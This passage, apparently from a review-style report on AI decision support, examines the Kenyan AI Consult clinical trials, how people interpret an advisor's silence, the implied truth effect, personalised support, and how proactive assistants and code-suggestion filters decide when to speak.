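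Clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the model's first response about any part of the visit was red fell from 45% to 35% with AI Consult, while it stayed at 45% to 50% in the comparison group. Korom and colleagues also found a fall when they counted only first responses about treatment. Such learning helps an advisor that has to limit its interruptions, because it makes later alerts unnecessary. However, some clinicians may just have learned what to write to satisfy the model.

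That possibility also affects the error rates, because the physicians judged only the written record. By the end, clinicians with AI Consult typically wrote notes of 600 characters, versus 490 in the comparison group. Better notes could explain much of the 32% reduction in history-taking errors. They are a less convincing explanation when a clinician removes an unnecessary antibiotic, because that changes the patient's treatment.

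The improvement required more of clinicians' time. They spent a median of 16.4 minutes per visit with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it, a substantial difference in a busy clinic. The gap was widest in visits with many checks, which suggests that clinicians spent the extra time dealing with the model's responses.

AI Consult uses an OpenAI model, and OpenAI paid for the study and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI, and most of the others worked for Penda. The random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much these ties could have influenced the results, but an independent trial was needed.

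### The 2026 trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that trial, which ran at all 16 clinics from April to July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinicians to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis.

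The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency or higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Failure occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment, however, the odds of failure were about 23% lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, which means no difference, so the trial did not show a difference in either direction.

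The raw and adjusted figures probably point in opposite directions because the two groups had different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients with AI Consult and 9% of those without it, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% of those with it and 13% of those without. If patients at some clinics are sicker, or more likely to come back, the group with more of those patients can have more failures even if its clinicians do better work.

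| | Failures without AI Consult | Failures with AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 60 of 2,000 (3%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1%) | 15 of 2,000 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics together | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 75 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

Here, AI Consult reduces failures by a quarter at each clinic, but its total is higher because more of its patients came from the clinic with sicker patients. The trial's statistical model accounts for differences between clinics and between clinicians, so a few clinicians with unusually many failures do not dominate the result. The estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, although each is very uncertain. The adjusted figure is the better guide, but it is still compatible with no benefit.

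The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit, because Agweyu and colleagues had planned it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR, in a report republished by Michigan Public, that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Many primary care patients also get better whatever the clinician does, as Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

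A panel of physicians rated the records of 2,000 visits. For clinicians with AI Consult, the odds of a higher rating were about 70% greater for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into the record, so some of the better writing may have come from the model. More specific measures showed little change. Among the feverish patients whose prescriptions the researchers checked, 76% received antibiotics with AI Consult and 79% without, and correct antibiotic use did not clearly differ.

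Agweyu and colleagues did not add incentives for clinicians to use the tool, whereas Penda had promoted it heavily during the 2025 study. This could have made the effect smaller. Their trial began in the same clinics four days after that study ended, so some clinicians in the comparison group may already have used AI Consult and learned from it. The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups, so the trial did not reproduce the three extra minutes seen in the earlier study.

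### How clinicians responded to a thousand red alerts

The trial's panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It judged the advice safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases (definitely in 49.4% and mostly in 42.4%), unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%, and neutral in the rest.

Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. That is far better than the typical response to drug-interaction alerts, but the two are only loosely comparable, because an override rate usually records whether a physician kept an order, while the panel judged how much of the advice a clinician had followed. A red alert may contain several suggestions, such as stopping one drug, ordering a test and asking about symptoms, and a clinician might follow only the easiest.

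The panel judged the clinician's decision on how far to follow the advice unjustified in 716 cases (71.6%). Clinicians ignored the advice completely in 232 cases, so counting only ignored alerts would miss at least 484 unjustified decisions, in which clinicians had followed some or all of the advice.

The 91.8% figure is good evidence that the advice behind red alerts was sound, but it doesn't show that clinicians needed the interruptions. A suggestion to record a child's breathing rate can be safe and appropriate even if the clinician has just counted it and is about to type it in. To evaluate the threshold, the panel would also have needed to judge whether each problem was serious enough for a pop-up and whether the clinician would have dealt with it anyway.

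### Would a different threshold work better?

Korom and colleagues provide some evidence that the colours separate better visits from worse ones. The table shows how often physicians found an error in each part of the visit, grouped by the model's final colour for that part.

| Final colour | Diagnostic errors | Treatment errors |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

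For choices of test, error rates differed little by colour, at 29.4% for red, 32.5% for yellow and 30.7% for green. A designer could therefore expect a stricter threshold to pick out riskier diagnoses and treatments, but not riskier choices of test.

The error rate for yellow treatments is high enough to question the boundary between yellow and red. If a missed treatment error is as bad as a needless pop-up, a pop-up is justified when the chance of an error is above 50%, as it is for yellow treatments. But a pop-up helps only if it names the right error and the clinician acts on it, and the table doesn't show whether either happens. Making every yellow alert red could also lead clinicians to ignore alerts about the most dangerous errors. Physicians also found an error in a third of the treatments that ended with a green tick.

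Neither the study nor the trial can show where the boundaries should be. Both compared care with and without AI Consult, and neither had a group that received the same advice under a different threshold. Penda loosened the threshold for red alerts, but it made other changes around the same time and did not keep a group on the old setting. The benefit could have come mainly from the pop-ups, from the optional yellow messages or from what clinicians learned over the weeks.

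The first month of the 2025 study shows that making an alert mandatory is not enough. Once Penda had made the pop-ups appear reliably, clinicians had to acknowledge them, but they could do so without reading them properly. A hospital that sees clinicians ignoring good alerts should therefore find out why before it changes the threshold. If the alerts arrive too late or clinicians don't understand why they matter, sending fewer will not solve the problem.

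AI Consult would be well suited to testing directly what an interruption adds to the advice. For borderline cases, the software could randomly show the same message as either a red pop-up or a yellow bell, then record whether the clinician fixed the problem. This would not measure alert fatigue, which builds up over many alerts, because every clinician would receive a mixture of both. To measure fatigue, Penda would have to assign some clinicians to a low threshold and others to a high one for several months, then compare how they respond to alerts that are red under both. Such a trial could count treatment errors instead of treatment failures. Physicians found treatment errors in about half of all visits, so the trial would need far fewer than 139,000 patients.

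## Over-reliance and what people infer from silence

A green tick in the Kenyan clinics did not guarantee that a treatment was sound, so a clinician who stops thinking after seeing one will miss some errors. The same can happen with an advisor that shows nothing when it has no objection.

*Over-reliance* means following advice, or trusting silence, when one's own judgment would have been better. *Under-reliance* means ignoring advice that would have improved the decision. Researchers often use a simpler measure. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Takayanagi, Hashimoto et al., 2025), for example, counts accepting any wrong recommendation as over-reliance and rejecting any right one as under-reliance. This measure is easy to apply but can be unfair to people. If advice is right 95% of the time and a physician has no way to spot the exceptions,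 following it is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong.

### Acting on warnings and relaxing without them

Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, separates two responses to a warning system. *Compliance* is acting when the system gives a warning, and *reliance* is leaving out precautions when it does not. A physician who spaces out the levofloxacin doses after an alert is complying. One who doesn't look up the kidney result because no alert appeared is relying. (The word is narrower here than in "over-reliance", which covers both responses.)

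According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), false alarms make people less willing to act on alerts (the "cry wolf" effect), while missed problems make them less willing to trust silence. But a missed problem doesn't reduce that trust if nobody notices it.

Reliance is also harder to observe than compliance. A hospital can measure compliance from its override records, but it has no record of the checks that physicians skipped.

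### How much silence should reassure people

If an advisor comments on every decision, people learn nothing from whether it speaks. If it speaks only when it suspects a mistake, its silence is evidence that the choice was right, and Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence.

Suppose a person makes the wrong choice 20% of the time, and the advisor flags 80% of the wrong choices and 10% of the right ones. Then

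Suppose a person makes an error in 20% of their decisions, and the advisor stays silent on 20% of those errors and on 90% of correct decisions. When the advisor is silent, the probability that the person has made an error falls from 20% to (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 5.3%.

The table shows the same calculation for 1,000 decisions.

| | Advisor speaks | Advisor stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
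| Wrong choices | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Right choices | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Chance of an error | 66.7% | 5.3% | 20% |

An error is almost three-quarters less likely when the advisor stays silent, so it makes sense to relax somewhat. But someone who reads silence as approval will miss the remaining 40 errors.

That leaves them worse off than having no advisor if their own checks used to catch more errors than the advisor does. Suppose they used to double-check every choice and caught 90% of the errors, which left 20. With the advisor, they correct every error it flags but stop double-checking the rest, so 40 errors get through. If they had also kept double-checking the choices it didn't flag, only about 4 errors would have remained, assuming that the check works equally well on errors the advisor misses.

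The same silence should also reassure beginners less than experts. When this advisor stays silent, an expert who is wrong 5% of the time still has a 1.2% chance of being wrong. For a beginner who is wrong half the time, the chance is 18%. Beginners therefore have the most reason to keep checking, but they may also be the most inclined to trust the advisor.

A stricter threshold makes warnings more reliable but silence less reassuring. Suppose the designers raise the threshold to reduce interruptions, and the advisor now flags 50% of the wrong choices and 2% of the right ones. Its warnings are right 86% of the time instead of 67%, but the chance of an error after silence rises from 5.3% to 11.3%. A person who notices only that the warnings have improved may start trusting the silence more, although they should trust it less.

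### Silence for other reasons

So far, the advisor has been silent only because it had not detected a mistake. Many of the rules in earlier sections also keep it silent for reasons unrelated to the quality of the person's choice. It may be unsure what the person will do, have used up its budget of messages, or expect the person to ignore the advice. In an earlier example, the software stayed silent for the last reason about an order with at least a 30% chance of being wrong. A physician who took this silence as approval would be badly misled, and would have no way to tell it apart from silence that meant the software had not detected a mistake.

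The effect of silence also depends on when the advisor normally gives advice. Silence from an advisor that usually speaks before people choose may discourage them from thinking in the first place, whereas if the advisor waits for a draft, the person has already done some thinking and silence can only discourage them from revising it. Waiting doesn't remove the problem entirely, because people who expect someone to catch their mistakes may draft less carefully.

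### The implied truth effect

Some of the clearest experiments on how people treat unflagged items come from research on misinformation. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when a website puts warnings on some false headlines but not all. Readers may assume that a headline without a warning has been checked and found true, when nobody has looked at it.

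Their mathematical model shows that this can be a reasonable inference. In a simple version, half of all headlines are true, and a reader believes that fact-checkers examine 40% of headlines and never make mistakes. After seeing no warning, the reader should put the probability that a headline is true at

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 62.5%,

up from 50%. If the fact-checkers also labelled the true headlines they had checked, a missing label would only mean that nobody had checked the headline, and the probability would go back to 50%.

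In the first experiment, 5,271 people recruited online rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. Half saw no warnings, and the other half saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" under six of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the average rating of the false headlines that carried it from 0.220 to 0.187. The average rating rose to 0.229 for false headlines without a warning and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true headlines. These effects are small, perhaps because many people overlooked the warning.

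In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing, and told everyone that fact-checkers had examined 75% of them. One group saw unmarked headlines, another saw a large red "FALSE" stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines, and a third also saw a "TRUE" stamp on three-quarters of the true ones.

| Headlines people would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
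|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |

When only false headlines had stamps, people became more willing to share false headlines without one. Adding "TRUE" stamps slightly reversed this effect. Answers to a follow-up question fit the model. In the "FALSE"-only group, 38% thought that unstamped headlines had passed a check, compared with 16% of those who saw both stamps.

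The stamps still did more good than harm in this experiment. Average willingness to share false headlines, stamped or not, fell from 29.8% to about 21%, because most of them had a stamp. Pennycook and colleagues warn that warnings could do more harm than good if they covered less than about a third of false headlines, but add that the effect on unlabelled headlines may shrink if people know that most headlines go unchecked.

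Their model suggests that this knowledge is crucial. Suppose again that the reader believes fact-checkers examine 40% of headlines. If that is true, 40% of false headlines get a warning, and the reader gives the rest a 62.5% chance of being true. Average belief in false headlines then falls from 50% to 37.5%. If the fact-checkers really examine only 10%, average belief rises to about 56%. In this simple model, a reader who knows the true coverage never believes false headlines more on average. The harm comes from overestimating how much the fact-checkers catch. A person with an AI advisor can make the same mistake.

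Two later studies found similar effects with labels for AI-generated images. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed 877 Instagram users in Germany six real and six AI-generated images. Some participants saw labels on three of the AI-generated images. On a scale from 0 to 1, the labels lowered belief in the labelled images by about 0.09 and raised belief in the unlabelled ones by 0.019. The increase was clear only for the real photographs (0.024), where more trust is desirable. The increase for unlabelled AI-generated images (0.011) could be due to chance, and the study was too small to tell whether the two increases differ. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found, in two experiments with 11,044 people, that labelling only some content made the rest seem more authentic.

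These experiments concern other people's headlines and pictures, so their results may not apply to advice about one's own decisions. The effect could be stronger for such advice, because silence would confirm something the person already believes. It could also be weaker, because a physician, for example, knows more about the patient than a reader knows about a headline.

The "TRUE" stamps suggest a remedy: marking the cases that the advisor has checked, as Penda did with its green tick. This lets people tell checked cases from unchecked ones, but it doesn't reduce the errors that the check misses, and it may make people trust those errors more. A designer could also display how many errors the advisor usually catches, because silence misleads people who overestimate that number.

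### Choosing the kind of support for each person

An advisor has options besides giving a full recommendation or staying silent. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a system to choose between four kinds of support: none, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both. Participants had to decide which of two sets of exercises suited a fictional person. For a man who wanted to become more flexible, the explanation might be that pilates helps with flexibility.

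The researchers first gave 142 people different kinds of support, chosen largely at random. They then used reinforcement learning to learn from the results which kind worked best in each situation. A situation included the topic, how well the person had done so far, whether the AI's recommendation was right, and the person's *need for cognition*, a measure of how much someone likes effortful thinking. The researchers optimized one version for right answers to the current question and another for learning, measured by right answers on a later test without help.

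Two experiments compared these versions with constant advising, in which people saw a recommendation and an explanation every time.

| | Experiment 1 (316 people) | Experiment 2 (964 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with support, then in the final test | 21, then 6 | 15, then 9 |
| Accuracy version against constant advising, on questions with support | More right answers | More right answers |
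| Learning version against constant advising, in the final test | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Learning version against accuracy version, in the final test | Better only for people with a low need for cognition | No clear difference |

Adapting the support improved accuracy. In the first experiment, people with a high need for cognition got 75% of questions right with the accuracy version, compared with 59% for people alone and 71% for the AI alone. The evidence on learning is much weaker, and neither experiment found that the learning version taught people more than constant advising did.

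The accuracy result also depends on an unrealistic advantage, which Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge. The system had information on whether each AI recommendation was right, and it often withheld the wrong ones. With only two options, that information also revealed the right answer. A real advisor could only estimate its own accuracy, so the improvement would probably be smaller. Silence from this system also mostly meant that the AI would have been wrong, so anyone who took it as approval of their own view would have misunderstood it.

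People with a high need for cognition pressed the button to request advice 52% of the time, compared with 21% for everyone else. Most people in the second group effectively went without advice because they had to ask for it.

In the second experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more from explanations alone than from constant recommendations, but they also went along with the AI's mistakes more often. This complicates the idea that people over-rely on AI because they don't think, since these participants may have thought about a misleading explanation and found it convincing. Both differences were only just significant (p = .04), and a comparison of all six groups found no clear difference in learning, so the result needs to be replicated.

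*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents Modiste, a system that starts with no information about a person and adapts during the session. For each new case, one version uses the most similar earlier cases to estimate how often the person goes wrong with each kind of support. It usually picks the kind with the lowest estimated error rate, but occasionally tries another to learn more.

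The researchers tested Modiste with 80 people on two tasks. In the first, 30 people classified 100 pictures of animals, either alone, with a model's prediction or with a summary of other people's answers. The researchers had degraded the images so that each kind of help was good for some animals and bad for others. By the end, people using Modiste made clearly fewer errors than those who always got the same kind of support. In the second task, the other 50 people answered 60 questions on mathematics, biology, computer science and US foreign policy, with or without answers from an early language model. People using Modiste did better than those working alone but no better than those who always saw the model's answers, because those answers helped most people.

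Personalised support is therefore most useful when no single kind of help is best throughout. The picture task was designed to meet this condition, and only five people used each version of the support in that task, compared with ten in the other. Modiste also needs immediate feedback on whether each answer was correct, which a hospital usually can't provide. Bhatt and colleagues measured errors while support was available, so their results don't show whether anyone became better at the task.

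### Changing how sure people feel

Takayanagi and colleagues propose changing the person's confidence instead of the advice. They asked 121 people to read a short summary of a company's call with investors and predict whether the company's share price would rise or fall. Participants answered on a slider, and the distance from the middle showed how sure they were. They then saw an AI's prediction and could change their answer.

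When the AI disagreed with them, people who felt sure switched to its prediction 23% of the time, and people who felt unsure switched 42% of the time. According to the paper, controlling people's confidence could improve performance by "nearly 50%".

| Share who switched to the AI's prediction | Felt sure | Felt unsure |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 27.9% | 41.2% |
| AI was wrong | 20.9% | 43.2% |

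The rise from 27.9% to 41.2% is a relative increase of about 48% in how often people accept correct advice, not in how often they make correct decisions. The calculation also assumes that a person made to feel unsure would behave like someone who already felt that way. It further assumes that the system knows when the AI is right, in which case it would have little need to influence anyone's confidence.

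The table also shows that people who felt unsure accepted wrong advice about as often as right advice. If confidence caused these rates, making everyone less sure would help only when the AI was right in more than about 63% of disagreements. Below that, people would accept more additional wrong advice than additional right advice.

The researchers showed that a simple model could predict with about 67% accuracy whether someone would feel sure, and that people felt surer after reading summaries with a more positive or negative tone. They suggest rewording such summaries to raise or lower confidence, but they did not test whether changing confidence changes reliance, and their experiment did not measure learning. Investors who discovered the rewording might well object, even if their decisions had improved.

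### Does rarer advice protect skill or make people too easy to persuade?

Selective advising may keep people in practice, because they have to decide more cases alone. AlphaGalileo's *AI Recommendations*, a press release about Buçinca's research, describes a cycle in which people who over-rely on AI learn less and then depend on it more. But the second experiment in that research took a median of 14 minutes, which is too short to observe anyone losing expertise. In Noti and Chen's experiment, people who received constant advice came to imitate the algorithm, while those who received well-timed advice kept more of their own judgment.

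Other results suggest that silence alone doesn't protect skill, and that the kind of help may matter more for learning than the amount. Buçinca and colleagues' system withheld support less often when it was optimized for learning than when it was optimized for accuracy, which suggests that people learned more from some information than from none. The Kenyan clinicians also seem to have learned from frequent automatic feedback.

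People may follow rare advice without thinking because they assume the advisor speaks only when it has a good reason. Noti and Chen's participants adopted the algorithm's number far more often when advice was rare. But this is over-reliance only if people also follow more of the bad advice. An advisor with a stricter threshold is right more often when it speaks, so people should follow it more.

Suppose that people who get constant advice follow 70% of right corrections and 30% of wrong ones, while people who rarely get advice follow 90% and 60%. If a wrong correction does as much harm as a right one does good, the rare advice's greater persuasiveness is an advantage as long as more than 60% of the corrections are right. Below 60%, the same corrections would do more good if people took them less seriously.

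Both claims could be true, since one is about decisions made with advice and the other is about what people can do without it. Researchers could test them by randomly assigning people to receive advice on every decision, on a random third of decisions, or on none. The advice would have to be equally accurate and described the same way in both advised groups, since wording may explain part of the effect of rarity in earlier experiments.

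The researchers would also need to plant some wrong recommendations in cases that both advised groups see. If rare advice makes people too easy to persuade, the group that gets it should follow more of these wrong recommendations, not just more of the good ones. To measure skill, the researchers would test everyone without the advisor before the experiment and again some weeks after it. If the group with rare advice did better in the later test than the group with constant advice, rare advice would have protected their skill or helped them learn. Comparing both with the group without advice would show which, because people also improve through practice alone.

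Because this design randomizes when the advisor speaks, its silence carries no information about errors. Testing whether people trust silence too much would require another group, whose advisor speaks only when it suspects a mistake. The researchers could then compare how often that group and people working alone on the same cases fail to catch the errors the advisor misses.

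## Deciding when to speak in conversations and computer work

An advisor that speaks only when it suspects a mistake needs a way to recognise one. In the bomb game it could compare two buttons, and in prescribing it can compare two doses, but a person writing a document or talking in a meeting has no fixed list of options. Suppose a researcher's draft grant application asks for £52,000, but the funder's rules, open in another window, set a limit of £50,000. An assistant that can see the screen has to work out what the researcher is trying to do, notice that the two numbers conflict, find a good moment to speak and explain the problem.

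Checking whether the predicted action differs from the recommended one does little to help the assistant decide when to speak. The researcher's next sentence will almost always differ from the one the assistant would write, and most of the differences don't matter. Some are also deliberate, since the researcher may have permission to exceed the limit or may plan to cut the budget tomorrow. *A Scenario-Knowledge-Driven Pipeline for Just-in-Time Assistance* (2026) lists among the risks of unrequested help that an assistant can misread a reasonable deviation as an error. Designers therefore need a test other than disagreement for when the assistant should speak.

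### A gate that decides before anything is written

In a common design, a *gate* determines whether the system should speak, and the part that writes runs only if the gate opens. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compares several such systems. One of them, the in-ear assistant LlamaPIE, uses a language model with 1 billion parameters as its gate and one with 8 billion to write.

The gate may run only after a cue. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) describes an assistant that runs a check when an event occurs in the editor, then helps only if a more specific condition is met. For the grant application, the assistant could run the check when the person saves the file and speak up only if the draft conflicts with the funder's rules.

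One drawback is that the gate decides without seeing the message, so it may open for a problem that the writer then explains badly. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* gives both jobs to one small model and scores them together, because a hint is useful only at a moment that needs one. *See, Foresee, Act* (2026), about an assistant for shops, makes holding back one of five options and forecasts the outcome of choosing it, so the assistant weighs silence against the other four.

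### Does the gate need a language model?

A language model can decide when to speak by rereading the person's recent activity at every check. This uses a lot of computing power, because the model runs even when it decides to stay silent. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a desktop assistant that checks every 15 seconds, or 240 times an hour.

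Their alternative is a small model that represents activity as a graph. The points in the graph are events, such as edits and page visits, and the files, applications and web pages involved. Lines connect each event to the items it involves and to the events before and after it. If the researcher returns to the budget five times, all five events connect to the same file, whereas a language model reading a log has to infer that five separate lines refer to one file. The graph model simultaneously scores whether the current event calls for help and how relevant each file or page is. If the first score is at least 0.5, a language model receives the history and the relevant items and writes a suggestion.

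Liu and colleagues compared nine gates on a public collection of recorded computer work. The table shows five of them. The first AUC measures how well the gate separates events that need help from those that don't. The second measures how well it separates events where every suggestion would be unwelcome from all the others. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Gate | AUC, help needed | AUC, help unwelcome | Time per event on a server | Time per event on a laptop |
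|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 0.585 | 0.496 | under 0.001 ms | under 0.001 ms |
| Graph model | 0.738 | 0.639 | 11 ms | 14 ms |
| Small language model (0.6 billion parameters), answers yes or no | 0.668 | 0.504 | 40 ms | 162 ms |
| Larger language model (8 billion), answers yes or no | 0.644 | 0.597 | 79 ms | 1,157 ms |
| Small language model that writes a suggestion first | 0.505 | 0.485 | 3,927 ms | 11,966 ms |

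The last gate writes a suggestion first and stays silent only if the result is empty. It took nearly four seconds per event and did no better than chance, which is a good argument for deciding whether to speak before writing the suggestion. The graph model was faster and more accurate than the language models. However, the largest language model tested had 8 billion parameters, so a leading model might still make a better gate. Even the graph model ranked events wrongly in more than a third of comparisons about unwelcome help.

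Liu and colleagues also added the graph model to 14 language models that had decided for themselves when to speak, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An AI judge scored the suggestions, and the F1 score, which reflects both missed opportunities and wrong suggestions, rose for every model, by 16.7 points on average. Without the graph model, some models spoke too often and others too rarely. Qwen3-8B caught 99% of the opportunities, but only 15% of its suggestions were right. DeepSeek-V4-Pro missed almost half of the opportunities.

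Better timing seems to explain only a small part of the improvement, and knowing what the person was working on helped more. Adding the gate to language models that had the list of relevant files and responded to every event raised F1 by 3.2 points. Replacing the relevant files with random ones lowered F1 by 8.6 points.

The gate's score is also a poor estimate of probability. It differed from the observed frequency by 33 percentage points on average, more than the simple rule's score did. The cut-off of 0.5 works well enough in this test, and F1 changed little between 0.4 and 0.6. But a designer who wanted to base the threshold on the consequences of speaking or staying silent would have to recalibrate the score first.

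### Filters for code suggestions

Code editors had gates of this kind before assistants that watch the whole screen became common. As a programmer types, the editor shows a suggested continuation in grey, and the programmer presses a key to accept it or keeps typing. Every suggestion therefore leaves a record of acceptance or rejection, which a designer can use to train a filter.

Hussein Mozannar and colleagues built an early filter from the records of 535 programmers who used the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. It weighs the expected benefit of a suggestion against the time it takes to check, using a series of models that predict whether the programmer will accept it. An early model can prevent a suggestion from being generated, and a later one can evaluate the finished suggestion and hide it. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports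 that the filter could avoid generating 13% of suggestions and hide 25% of the rest, and that programmers would have rejected 95% of the hidden ones. This evaluation replayed old records, so it could not show how people would behave with the filter switched on.

De Moor and colleagues tested similar models on people using JetBrains code editors. A filter that hid finished suggestions raised the acceptance rate by 33% to 48%, depending on the programming language, but the share of code that came from suggestions fell by 10% to 14%. With only 62 to 151 people in each group, those falls could be due to chance. A larger test, with about 3,500 people, used a model that decides whether to request a suggestion at all. The acceptance rate rose by 2.7% and the share of code from suggestions fell by 2.4%, and both changes were statistically significant. A company that tracked only the acceptance rate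 would have missed that people were getting slightly less of their code from the tool.

Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, report a much bigger gain. Their filter uses behaviour such as typing speed, pauses and switching between files to predict whether a developer will accept a suggestion, and it never reads the code. After they introduced it, the acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2%, and the filter blocked about 35% of requests.

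The filter can't have caused all of that rise by removing bad suggestions. Out of 1,000 requests, programmers would originally have accepted 184. Even if the filter blocked 350 requests and never blocked a suggestion that someone would have accepted, the rate would rise only to 184 out of 650, or 28.3%. The rest of the rise may have come from the nine active programmers getting used to the tool, or paying more attention to suggestions once these were rarer. The study compared two periods without a group that kept using the unfiltered version, so its results can't separate these explanations.

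### Why acceptance is a poor measure of usefulness

An acceptance rate counts every accepted suggestion equally, however much it helps. Suppose a code editor makes 100 suggestions. Sixty of them finish a word or close a bracket, and the programmer accepts half of these, saving two seconds each time. The other 40 each point out a missing error check. The programmer accepts only 15% of these, but each accepted one saves five minutes of later work. The overall acceptance rate is 36%, and the suggestions save 31 minutes. A filter that hides the error-check suggestions would raise the acceptance rate to 50% but reduce the time saved to one minute.

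Acceptance and rejection are also imperfect measures of whether a suggestion helped. De Moor and colleagues cite research in which programmers often accepted code and put off checking it until later, so an accepted suggestion may contain an error that nobody has found yet. A rejected suggestion may have helped by drawing attention to a bug that the programmer then fixed in their own way. Dismissing good advice because it interrupts a thought also leaves the same record as dismissing bad advice. A filter trained on such records may learn to withhold the advice entirely instead of delaying it briefly.

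A filter also biases its own records, as does any advisor that is sometimes silent. De Moor and colleagues had to switch off their existing models to collect unbiased training data. Without such data, an assistant that hides whatever a person tends to reject could keep hiding it long after the person would have started to find it useful.

Predicting whether people will accept a suggestion still works well for saving computing power and reducing clutter, where wrongly hiding one does little harm. It is much less suitable for warnings, which matter most when people don't want to hear them.

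### Speaking too early

Language models that watch someone work tend to step in quickly. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) had "teacher" models read a simulated student's reasoning, 50 characters at a time, on problems from mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers. The teacher could intervene once per problem. On average, the four teachers intervened in 90% of cases, after seeing only 18% of the reasoning. GPT-5.2 intervened in 98% of the cases where the student would have found the right answer alone. Instructing the models to intervene only when truly necessary made little difference.

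When the same models saw the complete reasoning and whether the final answer was right, however, they intervened in 54% of cases, and in fewer than 3% of those where the student was right. So they could tell in hindsight when help was needed, but not while the student was still working. In a comparison on 30 brain teasers, people who saw the reasoning bit by bit intervened less often and later than the models did, and they tended to give hints, while the models gave solutions.

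In *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in group conversations. Their benchmark, PITCH, takes the message as given and tests only the timing. Eighty-nine people held 35 typed conversations in groups of two to four, to discuss research or plan something such as a trip. Afterwards, they wrote 384 factual messages that could have helped, for example with hotel prices. Group members marked the best moment for each message and the range of moments they would have accepted, or said it should not appear at all.

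People who had been in the same conversation often disagreed about the best moment for a message. They all agreed for only 30% of messages, and for a tenth of messages their choices were at least 19 turns apart. For 77% of messages, though, at least one moment was acceptable to everyone. When people reconsidered after seeing the others' choices, they kept the same best moment 85% of the time. Wang and colleagues point out that a message can have several good moments. For example, a suggestion about snacks could have helped one group when food first came up or when the topic returned much later.

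The researchers then asked 15 models to place the messages, and compared them with people who had not taken part in the conversations.

| | Matched someone's best moment | Fell within someone's acceptable range |
|---|---|---|
| Random moment | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Models, turn by turn | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| Models, turn by turn but seeing five turns ahead | 22.4% | 52.2% |
| Outside people, turn by turn | 23.7% | 53.7% |
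| Models, with the whole conversation | 57.8% | 92.7% |

When deciding turn by turn, the models placed 46.4% of messages too early, before anyone's acceptable range had begun, and only 1.0% too late, after everyone's had ended. Outsiders were too early 39.7% of the time. The average model did slightly worse than the outsiders, but the best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, did better than them, matching someone's best moment 32.8% of the time.

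Wang and colleagues used another model to classify the reasons that models gave for speaking. In 92.8% of cases, the reason was only that the message was relevant to the current turn. In 0.14%, the reason addressed whether a later moment might be better. This suggests that the models were using the wrong test for when to speak, because a hotel price can be relevant as soon as someone mentions a city but is most useful when the group starts choosing where to stay.

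Checking at every turn also makes early mistakes likely in a long conversation, even for a gate that is accurate on individual turns. If the right moment comes after 25 turns and the gate has a 3% chance of wrongly triggering at each earlier turn, the chance that it speaks too early is 1 − 0.97²⁵, or about 53%. Bringing this below 10% would require an error rate of about 0.4% per turn.

PITCH is a better test of when to speak than of whether to speak. The participants wrote the messages to be helpful, and only 4% of their judgments were against showing a message. They also made those judgments afterwards, about a conversation that the message had not interrupted.

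### When a group gets stuck

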